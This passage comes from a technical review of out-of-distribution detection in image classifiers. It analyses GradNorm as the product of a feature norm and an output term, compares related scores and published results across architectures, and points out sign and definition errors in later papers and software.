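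One argument for the gradient is that Huang and colleagues found the product by differentiating a loss. Igoe and colleagues knew of no earlier work that recommended V for OOD detection, and they built their own products by replacing parts of GradNorm's formula. The gradient also fixes the zero point of each factor, which affects the ranking of images when the factors are multiplied. Adding a constant to every logit leaves GradNorm unchanged, but it can change how ‖h‖₁ times energy ranks images, because it changes the product more for images with a larger ‖h‖₁.

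Deriving scores from gradients has produced useful formulas, but not reliably. ExGrad comes from an equally natural gradient but reaches only 0.694 on ImageNet, well below MSP.

### Combining the factors in other ways

Once the factors are separated, they don't have to be multiplied. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe GradNorm as a combination of two scores and object to multiplying them for two reasons. First, adding a constant to one factor can completely change how the product behaves. Second, they want the detector to reject both OOD images and ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The feature norm is useless for finding the classifier's mistakes, so multiplying every image's confidence by it hurts performance on this broader task.

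Their alternative, SIRC, lets the feature norm matter only when it is unusually low. Let S₁ be an output score such as MSP, with maximum S₁max, and let S₂ be the feature norm. Then

SIRC = −(S₁max − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first bracket measures the network's uncertainty, and the second is a penalty that multiplies it. Here a is three standard deviations below the mean feature norm of ID images, and b is one over that standard deviation. The penalty is 1.05 at the mean norm and approaches 1 for longer feature vectors, so increasing the norm beyond the mean barely changes the score. The penalty rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and 8.4 at five. An image with an MSP of 0.9 and a norm five standard deviations below the mean gets the same score as one with an MSP of 0.2 and an average norm. The method needs statistics from ID data but no OOD examples.

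Xia and Bouganis trained three architectures on 200 ImageNet classes, five times each, and tested them on nine OOD sets. For a ResNet-50, they measured how well each score separated correctly classified ID images from the rest:

| AUROC, ResNet-50 | Misclassified ID images | OOD images, average |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| Feature norm | 0.481 | 0.782 |
| GradNorm | 0.602 | 0.852 |

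SIRC with MSP and the feature norm reached an AUROC of 0.915 on OOD images, and lost less than 0.002 on the misclassified ones compared with MSP. Its FPR95 on OOD images was 40.27, against 43.25 for MSP and 44.41 for GradNorm. These gains over MSP are small, but SIRC avoids GradNorm's worst failures. On classes closely related to the 200, SIRC and MSP both had an AUROC of 0.856, while GradNorm had 0.629. On microscope images of colorectal cancer, where the feature norm is very informative, GradNorm reached 0.990, SIRC 0.958 and MSP 0.949. SIRC gained less than GradNorm there because it limits the feature norm's influence, which also protects it when the norm is a poor signal.

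The setting partly favours MSP, because counting only correct predictions as ID removes many of the low-confidence ID images that MSP would score like OOD ones. Still, results from five training runs per architecture are more reliable than results from one checkpoint, and Xia and Bouganis found considerable variation between runs on several OOD sets.

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split MaxLogit into two factors by treating the class weight vectors as equal in length and ignoring the bias. MaxLogit is then the feature norm (here L2) times the largest cosine between h and a class weight vector. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the cosine alone had an AUROC of 0.818 and the norm alone 0.569. MaxLogit had 0.810, so including the norm slightly lowered performance. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution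 Detection* likewise argues that the cosine can be enough by itself.

Zhang and Xiang kept both parts and added them, after scaling each by its total over ID data:

DML = λ · (largest cosine) + (feature norm)

They chose the weight λ using images of random noise. On CIFAR-100 this raised the AUROC to 0.823.

On ImageNet, however, GradNorm did slightly better than this more flexible combination on AUROC and much better on FPR95. With a ResNet-50 that Zhang and Xiang trained themselves, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.876 and an FPR95 of 40.70, against 0.873 and 54.74 for DML. GradNorm's FPR95 was lower on all four OOD sets. This is some of the best evidence for GradNorm's particular product, since DML also uses the feature norm and has a tuned weight, yet it accepted many more OOD images. The methods differ in their norm and output term as well as in how they combine them, so the result does not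 show that multiplying is better than adding.

Zhang and Xiang also trained a classifier that computes its logits from cosines, using a loss that pulls features towards their class mean. These changes raised GradNorm's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.528 to 0.908, and that of the feature norm alone from 0.569 to 0.899. One would expect such similar gains if GradNorm depends on how well the feature norm separates the images.

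### Other networks

The 2026 comparison by Hassan and colleagues shows how risky it is to generalise from one ImageNet checkpoint. They tested existing detectors on six architectures and five OOD sets:

| Average AUROC | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.830 | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.947 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.827 | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.918 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.920 |
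| Swin-B | 0.818 | 0.625 | 0.822 | 0.285 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.825 | 0.756 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.396 | 0.881 |

On the first three networks, all older convolutional designs, GradNorm is comparable to energy, and SCALE, a forward-only method, beats both. On ConvNeXt-B, GradNorm is worse than guessing. MSP still has an AUROC of 0.743 there, so output confidence is still informative, and the feature norm probably causes GradNorm's failure. SCALE also fails on two of the newer networks, so forward-only methods are not more reliable in general.

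Even on the ResNet-50, GradNorm's advantage depends on the OOD images. On NINCO, a set of images that people checked to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.741, below energy's 0.797 and MSP's 0.799, although its FPR95 was a few points lower than theirs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link such reversals to the geometry of the trained features. In many classifiers, the features of each class bunch tightly around their mean, and the means line up with the class weight vectors, which is called neural collapse. In their benchmark of convolutional networks and vision transformers, scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better when collapse was strong, while gradient-based scores and scores that model the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when it was weaker. By measuring collapse on the training data alone, they could predict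 a shortlist of good detectors for a new architecture. The shortlist's average shortfall from the best available detector was 55 to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single detector applied everywhere.

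## Do the explanations given for gradient scores survive the factorisation?

Lee and AlRegib found larger gradients for unfamiliar images, and Huang and colleagues found larger gradients for familiar ones. Both findings can be right, because the groups backpropagated different losses and the loss determines which images have larger gradients.

A training step moves the weights by an amount proportional to the gradient, so Lee and AlRegib treat the gradient's size as the distance to a network that would represent the image properly. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis because, on this view, a large change means that the network lacks good features for the image.

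Huang and colleagues base their explanation on the network's output, not on missing features. The prediction for a familiar image should concentrate on one class and so diverge widely from the uniform target, and they expect a large divergence to come with a large gradient.

Igoe and colleagues describe both groups as using the divergence from a uniform distribution, which would make the two explanations contradictory. But Lee and AlRegib used binary cross-entropy with a label of all ones. With the usual sigmoid for each class, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the output term of that loss at the last layer is the average of 1 − σ(z_k), which depends on the overall level of the logits. Suppose there are ten classes, and a familiar image has one logit at 9 and the others at −1, while an unfamiliar image has all ten at 0. The output terms are 0.66 for the familiar image and 0.50 for the unfamiliar one.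 Lowering every logit by 3 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the output terms become 0.88 and 0.95, so the unfamiliar image now has the larger one. Confidence alone therefore does not determine which image has the larger output term at the last layer under Lee and AlRegib's loss.

### How the target sets the sign

Huang and colleagues plotted GradNorm's feature norm U and output term V for ImageNet, and both tend to be higher for in-distribution images. Their rationale explains why V is higher, but not why U is.

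With the predicted label as the target, the gradient norm is 2(1 − p_max)‖h‖₁. Training pushes 1 − p_max down on familiar images, which is the reason Huang and colleagues give for the smaller gradients they found there. The feature norm works against this. The earlier three-class example shows the effect when h is rescaled:

| h multiplied by | GradNorm | Predicted label | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
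| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 6.89 | 1.11 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 15.83 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

GradNorm increases with each row of the table, while the other two scores increase and then decrease. A long feature vector gives a small predicted-label gradient because the prediction is nearly certain, and a very short one gives a small gradient because the feature norm is a factor in the gradient. No single threshold separates these two cases. This problem is probably milder for real OOD images, which are not shrunken copies of ID images, but it is still the likely source of the overlap between ID and OOD scores.

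Huang and colleagues offer a different reason for the poor performance of the predicted label, namely that the uniform target uses information about all the labels. Their own results allow a check, because they tested both output terms without the feature norm on the same network. MSP ranks images exactly as 1 − p_max does, in reverse. On the SUN scenes, the figures are:

| FPR95 in % on SUN, lower is better | Output term alone | Times the feature norm |
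|---|---|---|
| Uniform target (V) | 69.5 | 46.5 |
| Predicted label (1 − p_max) | 80.0 | 94.8 |

The last figure follows from the reported gap of 48.35 points between the two gradient scores. Random scores would give 95, so the predicted-label gradient is practically useless here. Without the feature norm, using all the labels improves the result by about 10 points. Including the feature norm improves the all-label score by 23 points and worsens the predicted-label score by 15. Most of the gap therefore comes from the feature norm's opposite effects on the two scores, and rather little from the extra labels.

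The damage is probably so large because, for the predicted-label score, the FPR95 threshold falls among the ID images with the largest gradients, many of which have uncertain predictions. For these images 1 − p_max is near its maximum of 1 and varies little, so the feature norm strongly affects the ranking. An uncertain ID image with a long feature vector then looks more OOD than a teapot with a short one, and the teapot is accepted as ID.

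### ExGrad's fall on ImageNet

Igoe and colleagues point out that ExGrad's two factors, the feature norm and the sum of variances Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k), have opposite trends. However, they do not use this conflict to explain why ExGrad's average AUROC drops from 0.925 on the small datasets to 0.694 on ImageNet. They say the reason for the drop is unclear and suspect that the sum of variances behaves differently when there are many more classes.

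The sum of variances alone, however, has an AUROC of 0.799 on ImageNet, slightly above MSP's 0.792. Its AUROC on the small datasets was 0.933, so 0.134 of ExGrad's total fall of 0.231 occurs even without the feature norm, and MSP has a similar fall. The remaining 0.097 arises because multiplying by the feature norm lowers AUROC by 0.008 on the small datasets and by 0.105 on ImageNet.

That opposing factors cause this extra loss is an inference, but the individual ImageNet sets give it some support:

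| AUROC | Feature norm alone | ExGrad's output term alone | ExGrad | Change from adding the feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.666 | −0.124 |
| iNaturalist | 0.743 | 0.884 | 0.769 | −0.115 |
| Textures | 0.728 | 0.750 | 0.651 | −0.099 |
| Places | 0.728 | 0.771 | 0.689 | −0.082 |

If ID images have longer feature vectors, the feature norm should hurt ExGrad most on the sets where the norm itself best separates ID from OOD images. The order in the table agrees with this, but four sets with a near-tie are weak evidence.

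The small datasets fit this account less well. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, the feature norm alone has an AUROC of 0.995, so the conflict is about as strong as it can be, yet multiplying by the feature norm lowers ExGrad's AUROC by only 0.025. With SVHN as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set, the multiplication raises ExGrad's AUROC by 0.027, although the account predicts a small drop.

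So the size of the damage depends on how much each factor varies relative to its own size, as well as on whether the factors oppose each other. If the output term runs from 0.001 to 0.5, making a feature vector 30% longer seldom changes the ranking, but it often does if the term runs from 0.3 to 0.9. Ten-class networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class for most ID images, which gives a range like the first, whereas an ImageNet classifier more often splits it between similar classes. This would explain why the damage to ExGrad occurs mainly on ImageNet, but nobody appears to have measured the two ranges.

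The account does not cover VarSum. The feature norm also harms VarSum on ImageNet, even though VarSum's factors point the same way. Igoe and colleagues treat the two failures as one puzzle, but VarSum may fail because it appears to be nearly constant in their calculation.

### Do unfamiliar images need larger updates?

The large-update explanation has a weakness that does not depend on any OOD experiment. A gradient measures how steeply the loss changes at the current weights, not how far the weights must move to fit a target. In a three-class network with a uniform target, logits of (50, 0, 0) must change ten times as much as logits of (5, 0, 0) to match the target, but GradNorm's output term is 1.33 for the first and 1.31 for the second.

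A last-layer gradient is also poorly suited to detecting missing features, because it is computed with h held fixed. Yet Huang et al. and Igoe et al. found that GradNorm performs better with last-layer gradients than with gradients of the whole network.

Lee and AlRegib's main evidence that gradients are larger on OOD images is a demonstration with an 18-layer network trained on MNIST. They compared its gradients on MNIST with those on four colour image datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN). The gradients were clearly smaller on MNIST, more so in some layers than in others, while the losses overlapped. But they chose MNIST because it was the simplest of the datasets. A white digit on a black background might produce smaller gradients than a photograph in almost any network, whether or not the network was trained on digits. The demonstration lacks the obvious control, a network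 trained on photographs and tested on digits. The high AUROCs of their full method don't show that OOD gradients are larger either, since a trained detector can learn to use small gradients as a sign of OOD images just as easily as large ones.

A warning in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, from the Python OOD-detection library pytorch-ood, is consistent with this worry. The library sums the squared gradient norms without training a detector, and its documentation says that AUROC tends to be around 0.5 when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex. The documentation attributes this to the loss of information about individual layers, which could also be true.

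Igoe and colleagues tried to test the explanation directly. They argue that fitting one image to a uniform target does not require the network to learn anything about images. It only has to flatten its output at that one point, and can do as it likes everywhere else. They therefore designed BatchGrad, which adds one labelled training image per class to the loss, so that a network could fit the whole set only with a real mapping from images to labels. The score is

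BatchGrad(x) = Σ_y p_y ‖∇_θ [log p_y(x) + Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i)]‖₁

where θ stands for the weights, x_i is the training image from class i and y_i is its label. If gradients reveal a need for new features, whole-network gradients should now beat last-layer gradients. Instead they had an average AUROC of 0.787, against 0.925 for the last layer, and Igoe and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

The separate dataset pairs make this result look much less decisive:

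| AUROC, ID / OOD | ExGrad, whole network | BatchGrad, whole network | ExGrad, last layer | BatchGrad, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| MNIST / SVHN | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| SVHN / MNIST | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.840 | 0.851 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 / MNIST | 0.918 | 0.502 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.919 | 0.920 |

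Nearly all of the difference comes from the two pairs that use the CIFAR-10 network, where whole-network BatchGrad is no better than guessing. Over the other four pairs, the averages are 0.929 for the whole network and 0.928 for the last layer. Whole-network ExGrad works well on CIFAR-10, so depth alone doesn't cause the failure, which appears when the training images enter the loss.

The formula suggests that the training images can remove the differences between test images' scores. The training images are the same for every test image, so they add the same vector c to every gradient. Let g_y be the test image's own gradient for label y. BatchGrad is then the average of ‖g_y + c‖₁ over labels drawn from p, and ExGrad is the same average without c. The derivation of ExGrad showed that the g_y average to zero. Suppose one entry of g_y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average absolute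 value is 1, but if c adds 3 to it, the possible values are 4 and 2, and the average is 3. For a more confident image whose entry is +0.1 or −0.1, the average is again 3. If every entry of c is larger in absolute value than the matching entry of g_y for every label, BatchGrad equals ‖c‖₁ for every image and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

If c is tiny, however, BatchGrad is practically the same as ExGrad, and most of the table looks like this. The CIFAR-10 figures would follow if the ten training images had large gradients in that network's earlier layers. Igoe and colleagues do not report the size of c, so this is a guess, but it fits both the 0.50s and the results elsewhere that nearly match ExGrad's. In either case, the score does not measure how hard it would be to learn the new image along with the old ones. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the network on the combined set and measure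 how much the weights in its earlier layers change.

BatchGrad therefore gives little reason to reject the large-update explanation. The better objections are that gradient size doesn't measure the distance to a solution and that the sign depends on the chosen loss. These objections undermine the explanation for GradNorm, but they don't show that gradients in earlier layers never respond to missing features.

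### GradNorm with the wrong sign

Some papers still attach the large-update explanation to GradNorm, which works the other way round. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in the introduction to *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* that smaller gradients on ID data inspired GradNorm, but in their review of related work they correctly state that its gradient norm is lower on OOD data.

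Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define GradNorm as the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input image, with the predicted label as the target, and treat larger values as OOD. This misstates the target, the variable and the sign, but the error doesn't affect their comparisons because GradNorm is not among the detectors they test.

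It could matter more for Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), who do test GradNorm in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. They describe it as the gradient with respect to the features entering the last layer, and say that OOD images tend to have larger values. For GradNorm's loss, that gradient is Wᵀ(p − u), where u is the uniform distribution, so it has no feature-norm factor and would be a different score. They report an average AUROC of 0.436 for GradNorm on CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network.

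The AUROC of 0.436 probably reflects a real failure rather than a reversed sign, though the paper's description isn't enough to tell. Reversing a score's sign turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so 0.436 would become 0.564. But the same paper gives GradNorm about 0.75 on two transformer networks, and correcting the sign throughout would turn that into an implausible 0.25. Zhang and Xiang also found GradNorm close to guessing on CIFAR-100, at 0.528.

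Software names add to the confusion. In pytorch-ood, the class called GradNorm implements a simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's method, while a separate class, GradNormKL, is an alternative that needs no trained detector. The code for the first class applies a softmax before the binary cross-entropy with a label of all ones. The loss is then −Σ_k log p_k, which is C times the divergence in Huang and colleagues' GradNorm plus a constant, so its gradient is C times theirs. However, the pytorch-ood class treats a larger gradient as evidence that an input is OOD, whereas Huang and colleagues treat it as evidence that the input is in-distribution.

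The documentation also suggests restricting the calculation to the last layer to approximate the version in OpenOOD, another detection library. This gives almost exactly the squared L2 version of Huang and colleagues' score, with the sign reversed. They measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for the L2 version on ImageNet, which would become about 0.21 under the library's sign convention. If a benchmark reported this number under the name GradNorm, the score would appear not to work, even though it is informative.

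## What does the feature norm measure, and when does it mislead?

GradNorm multiplies an output term by the feature norm, which helps only if familiar images have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar images have the longer vectors, the multiplication pushes the score the wrong way. Igoe and colleagues tested GradNorm on six pairings of small datasets. Ranking the pairings by GradNorm's AUROC gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the AUROC of the feature norm alone (a rank correlation of 0.83), and a rather different order from ranking them by the output term's (0.43). Six pairings are few, but they suggest that the feature norm's performance on a pairing predicts GradNorm's.

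### Why training lengthens familiar feature vectors

Without the bias term, every logit scales with the length of the feature vector h. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) starts from this fact. Cross-entropy training pushes the predicted probability of the correct class toward 1 for every training image. Softmax only approaches 1 as the gaps between logits grow, and a longer feature vector widens all the gaps at once.

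The size of this pressure is easy to work out. Multiply h by a factor s and differentiate the loss −log p_y at s = 1:

d(−log p_y)/ds = Σ_k p_k z_k − z_y

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits. If the network classifies the image correctly, z_y is the largest logit and exceeds that average, so the derivative is negative and lengthening h lowers the loss. For the toy cat photograph with logits (4, 1, 0), the derivative is −0.21, and doubling the feature vector would reduce the loss from 0.066 to 0.003.

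This explains why the feature vectors of training images grow, but not why those of other images stay shorter. Training could double every feature vector, ID and OOD alike, without changing the ranking by norm. It could also enlarge W and leave the features unchanged. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the feature norms overall, yet ID and OOD images remain clearly separated.

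Some of their own networks strengthen the objection. These networks rescale the final embedding to unit length before computing logits, so lengthening the hidden features doesn't change the loss, biases aside. The L1 norm of those features still had an average AUROC of 0.924 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

The simple account does not consider which patterns the features respond to. Training strengthens features that respond to patterns in the training classes, so an image without those patterns should activate them less. This is plausible for a photograph of a teapot shown to an animal classifier, but the loss does not guarantee it, because it is computed only on images of animals.

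### A classifier hidden in the features

Park and colleagues (2023) try to supply the missing step by showing that the norm is a kind of confidence. In a network of linear layers and rectifiers (functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), the logits can be written as z = Ca, where a is the vector of activations at any hidden layer and C is a matrix. For the last hidden layer C is W, but for earlier layers it depends on the image, because different images activate different neurons.

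Replacing every entry of C with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a cruder classifier called the "hidden classifier". Its logit for class k is the sum of the activations that count in favour of k minus the sum of those that count against it. If the active neurons are exactly those with a positive sign for the correct class, nothing is subtracted and that class's hidden logit equals ‖a‖₁, the feature norm. No hidden logit can be higher, so the norm is then the hidden classifier's largest logit.

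For activations that are never negative, the general relation is simple:

‖a‖₁ − (hidden logit of class k) = 2 × (total activation of neurons whose sign for class k is −1)

A small example has three features and three classes, with the signs (+, −, +), (+, +, −) and (−, +, +).

| Feature vector | L1 norm | Hidden logits | Largest hidden logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 3, 1, −1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

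Both vectors have the same norm, but only the first matches a class. The norm is therefore an upper limit on the hidden classifier's confidence, and a long feature vector can still produce low confidence.

The claim that the two are equal depends on the strong assumption that training has aligned the signs for each labelled ID image. At the last layer, W is the same for all images, so every image of a class would have to activate the same neurons. Photographs of one ImageNet class vary too much for this to hold exactly. The theorem also leaves out biases, though Park and colleagues (2023) argue that it still holds with biases as long as the classification doesn't depend mostly on them.

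To get from confidence to OOD detection, the proof that OOD images have smaller norms also assumes that the hidden classifier's largest logit is lower for them, by enough to cover the mismatched activation. The paper bases this assumption on earlier theory about classifier confidence, which has its own regularity conditions. The argument therefore replaces the question of why OOD images have short feature vectors with the question of why they don't match any class's pattern. The second question is easier to think about, but the argument doesn't rule out an OOD image that activates many neurons in the wrong combination.

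The experiments fit an approximate version of the theorem. In a five-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the norm and hidden confidence shrank during training as the hidden classifiers became more accurate. On a ResNet-18, the largest hidden logit detected out-of-distribution inputs with an average AUROC of 0.942, against 0.924 for the norm, so the two are not equal. Subtracting the mismatched activation improved detection, which means some of the activation included in the norm is misleading.

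Park and colleagues (2023) also varied the labels. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with the real classes, with random binary labels, with a separate label for each image, and with one label for everything. Training with the single label did not produce a norm that could detect OOD images. With random labels, the norm separated OOD images from the training images but not from new ID images. With separate labels, it also separated OOD images from new ID images, provided the training used altered copies of each image. The norm thus depends on what the network has learned to tell apart, which need not be meaningful categories, and with random labels it mostly reflects memorised images.

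### Is the norm a second confidence measure?

The feature norm is a measure of confidence in the theorem's sense, but not in the ordinary sense of how likely the prediction is to be right. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, it separated correct predictions from mistakes no better than guessing. A photograph of a husky that the network mistakes for a malamute can have a long feature vector because it is full of dog features, and the norm depends on how much evidence there is. The probabilities p depend on how that evidence divides between classes.

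This is also why the norm can add information to p, which can be the same for an image that strongly activates the features of two breeds and for one that weakly activates a feature of a single class. But for the same reason, the norm can also vary with image properties unrelated to the classes. In examples that Yu and colleagues show from an ImageNet network, visually simple images have low norms and complex ones have high norms.

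### Neurons that switch off

In the hidden classifier, a familiar image should switch some neurons on and others off. With ReLU a neuron that switches off contributes zero, so the L1 norm doesn't register it. Park and colleagues (2023) therefore divide the norm by the number of active neurons:

NAN(x) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

NAN stands for negative-aware norm, and ‖h‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of h. The score is the average of the nonzero activations. It is 1.5 for (2, 0, 1) and 3 for (3, 0, 0), although both vectors have an L1 norm of 3.

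Whether this helps depends on the layer. A projection head is a small extra network on top of the usual features. It is common in contrastive training, which teaches a network to place related images close together.

| ID data and features | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pooled features | 0.933 | 0.936 | 40.42 | 38.86 |
| CIFAR-10, projection head | 0.924 | 0.949 | 43.02 | 30.08 |
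| ImageNet, pooled features | 0.871 | 0.863 | 44.67 | 46.56 |
| ImageNet, projection head | 0.580 | 0.923 | 95.22 | 31.59 |

The large gain in the last row comes almost entirely from counting the nonzero features. Averaged over the same four OOD sets, 1/‖h‖₀ alone has an AUROC of 0.915, while the L1 norm alone performs close to chance. On ordinary pooled features, which GradNorm uses in a ResNet, the correction helps little on CIFAR-10 and slightly hurts on ImageNet. One likely reason is that pooling averages each feature over many positions in the image, so the average is zero only if the feature is zero at every position.

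The ImageNet result also fits with Igoe and colleagues' results, where the best feature term on ImageNet was the L0.3 norm. This norm scores an image higher for activating many features, whereas NAN scores it lower. For pooled ImageNet features, the evidence favours not lowering the score.

### The norm of an earlier block

A convolutional network stacks blocks of layers, and each block produces a map of activations for every feature, or channel. To compute a norm for each block, Yu and colleagues set negative activations to zero, take the L2 norm of each channel over all positions, and average over channels. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images activated the last block strongly enough that their norms overlapped with those of ID images, but the norm of the block before it separated the two well.

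To choose a block without OOD data, they cut training images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. The shuffled images keep their colours and edges but lose their objects. For each block, they divide each original image's feature norm by its shuffled copy's, average these ratios, and pick the block with the highest average.

They then put the selected norm into existing scores. The direction of h stays the same, but its length is replaced with the norm from the selected block. The averages cover six OOD sets and five training runs:

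| AUROC, CIFAR-10 as ID | MSP | MSP, new norm | Energy | Energy, new norm | Selected norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.919 | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.967 | 0.944 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.973 |
| VGG-11 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.912 |

Every score improved, so the length of h was making MSP and energy perform worse on these networks. Both factors of GradNorm depend on that length, so the same fix might also help GradNorm, but the experiment did not include it.

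Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the order of operations in a ResNet block. The standard block applies batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data, after the convolution. It then adds the result to the block's input, which can inflate the norm for visually complex OOD images. Moving the normalisation before the convolution in a ResNet-18 raised the selected norm's AUROC from 0.944 to 0.959.

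An earlier block is not always better. On ImageNet, the method chose the second-to-last block of a ResNet-50 but the last block of VGG-16 and MobileNetV3. With VGG-16, the last-block norm had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for energy. How the norm is measured may matter as much as the depth. Suppose a channel has 49 positions. An activation of 7 at one position and an activation of 1/7 at every position both average 0.143, so average pooling can't distinguish a strong local response from a weak one everywhere. The L2 norm over positions does distinguish them, giving 7 for the first and 1 for the second.

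The selected norm also did worse than energy on the Places scenes, with an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.903 using the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. According to Yu and colleagues, these scenes are about as visually complex as CIFAR-10's images, so the norm has to separate them by content alone.

### Removing the norm

A more direct test is to remove the norm and measure the effect. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), a different group from the 2023 one, did this in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* while developing a score based on the curvature of the loss. They divided h by ‖h‖^α before the last layer, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 gives all feature vectors the same length. ReAct, in the table below, is energy computed after clipping unusually large activations.

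| AUROC (FPR95 in %) | Norm kept | Partly removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 0.898 (37.21) | 0.919 (28.22) | 0.920 (27.84) |
| CIFAR-10, ReAct | 0.893 (51.12) | 0.921 (33.74) | 0.921 (33.75) |
| ImageNet-200, MSP | 0.874 (43.19) | 0.883 (40.62) | 0.877 (40.39) |
| ImageNet-200, energy | 0.875 (45.01) | 0.874 (44.82) | 0.649 (87.96) |
| ImageNet-200, ReAct | 0.881 (42.10) | 0.880 (41.84) | 0.623 (88.98) |

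Removing the norm improves both energy and ReAct on CIFAR-10 but makes them much worse on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Park and colleagues (2026) conclude that the norm's usefulness depends on the complexity of the dataset. They think the direction of h is often enough for simple datasets, where large norms mainly add overconfidence, while on ImageNet the norm carries finer semantic information.

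The MSP row for ImageNet-200 doesn't fit this so well, because MSP also depends on the norm, through the logits, yet removing the norm did no harm. Part of energy's collapse may come from the scale of the logits and not from lost information. Suppose an image has a feature vector of length 20, a top logit of 15 and zeros for the other 199 classes. Its energy is 15, against 5.3 for an image whose logits are all zero. Dividing by the norm reduces the top logit to 0.75 and the difference in energy to 0.006. Adding 0.01 to all the logits would change the energy by more than that, but it wouldn't affect the classification or MSP, because softmax cancels the shift. With ten classes the difference in energy would be 0.106, which may be why ReAct still works on CIFAR-10.

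A cleaner experiment would give every feature vector the average ID length instead of length 1. That would remove the differences in length between images but keep the logits at their usual scale. No one has run this experiment, but the fall from 0.875 to 0.649 probably overstates how much the norm contributes on ImageNet. The norm does contribute something, at least on the network that Huang and colleagues used, where multiplying V by it improved detection.

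### When unfamiliar images have the longer feature vectors

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, challenge the premise that in-distribution images have larger feature norms than OOD images. They plotted L2 feature norms for a range of ImageNet classifiers, with and without pretraining on larger datasets. Images from NINCO, an OOD set hand-checked for ImageNet objects, tended to have larger norms than ImageNet's own images. Artificial images such as noise had small norms on most models. They note that the findings of Park and colleagues (2023) came mostly from simple networks with very long training, and suggest that norm-based detectors may need special training schemes.

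The pattern did not hold on a SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, where many NINCO images had comparatively short feature vectors. The norms also varied strongly between ImageNet classes, which is a problem for any score with a single threshold. An ordinary photograph from a class with short feature vectors can look less familiar than an OOD image that resembles a class with long ones.

Müller and Hein studied the Mahalanobis score, which on most of the models they examined has the opposite bias to GradNorm and treats images with short feature vectors as familiar. When they halved the length of the OOD images' feature vectors on the SwinV2-B, the detector classified all of the images as ID. When they doubled the length, it classified none as ID. The detector also failed on 10 of 17 kinds of artificial image, but on none after they gave all feature vectors the same length. GradNorm should detect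 these artificial images easily, if their feature norms are small, and have trouble with natural images like NINCO's. It did worse on NINCO than energy and MSP with the ResNet-50 that Hassan and colleagues tested. The feature norm is the likely cause, but nobody reported the norms for that network.

Some architectures alter what the norm measures. Park and colleagues (2023) note that a standard vision transformer ends in layer normalisation, which can cancel the information in the norm. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each feature vector to a mean of 0 and a fixed variance, then applies learned weights. Before those weights are applied, all vectors have the same L2 norm, and their L1 norms can differ only in how evenly the activation is spread. For example, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) both have an L2 norm of 2, but L1 norms of 4 and 3.46.

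If familiar images concentrate their activation in a few features, their L1 norm will be lower, which will push their GradNorm scores down when they should be higher than those of unfamiliar images. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, also applies layer normalisation just before its last layer, so this effect could explain why GradNorm did worse than guessing on ConvNeXt-B. Measuring the norm alone could test this guess.

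### Does GradNorm fail where the norm does?

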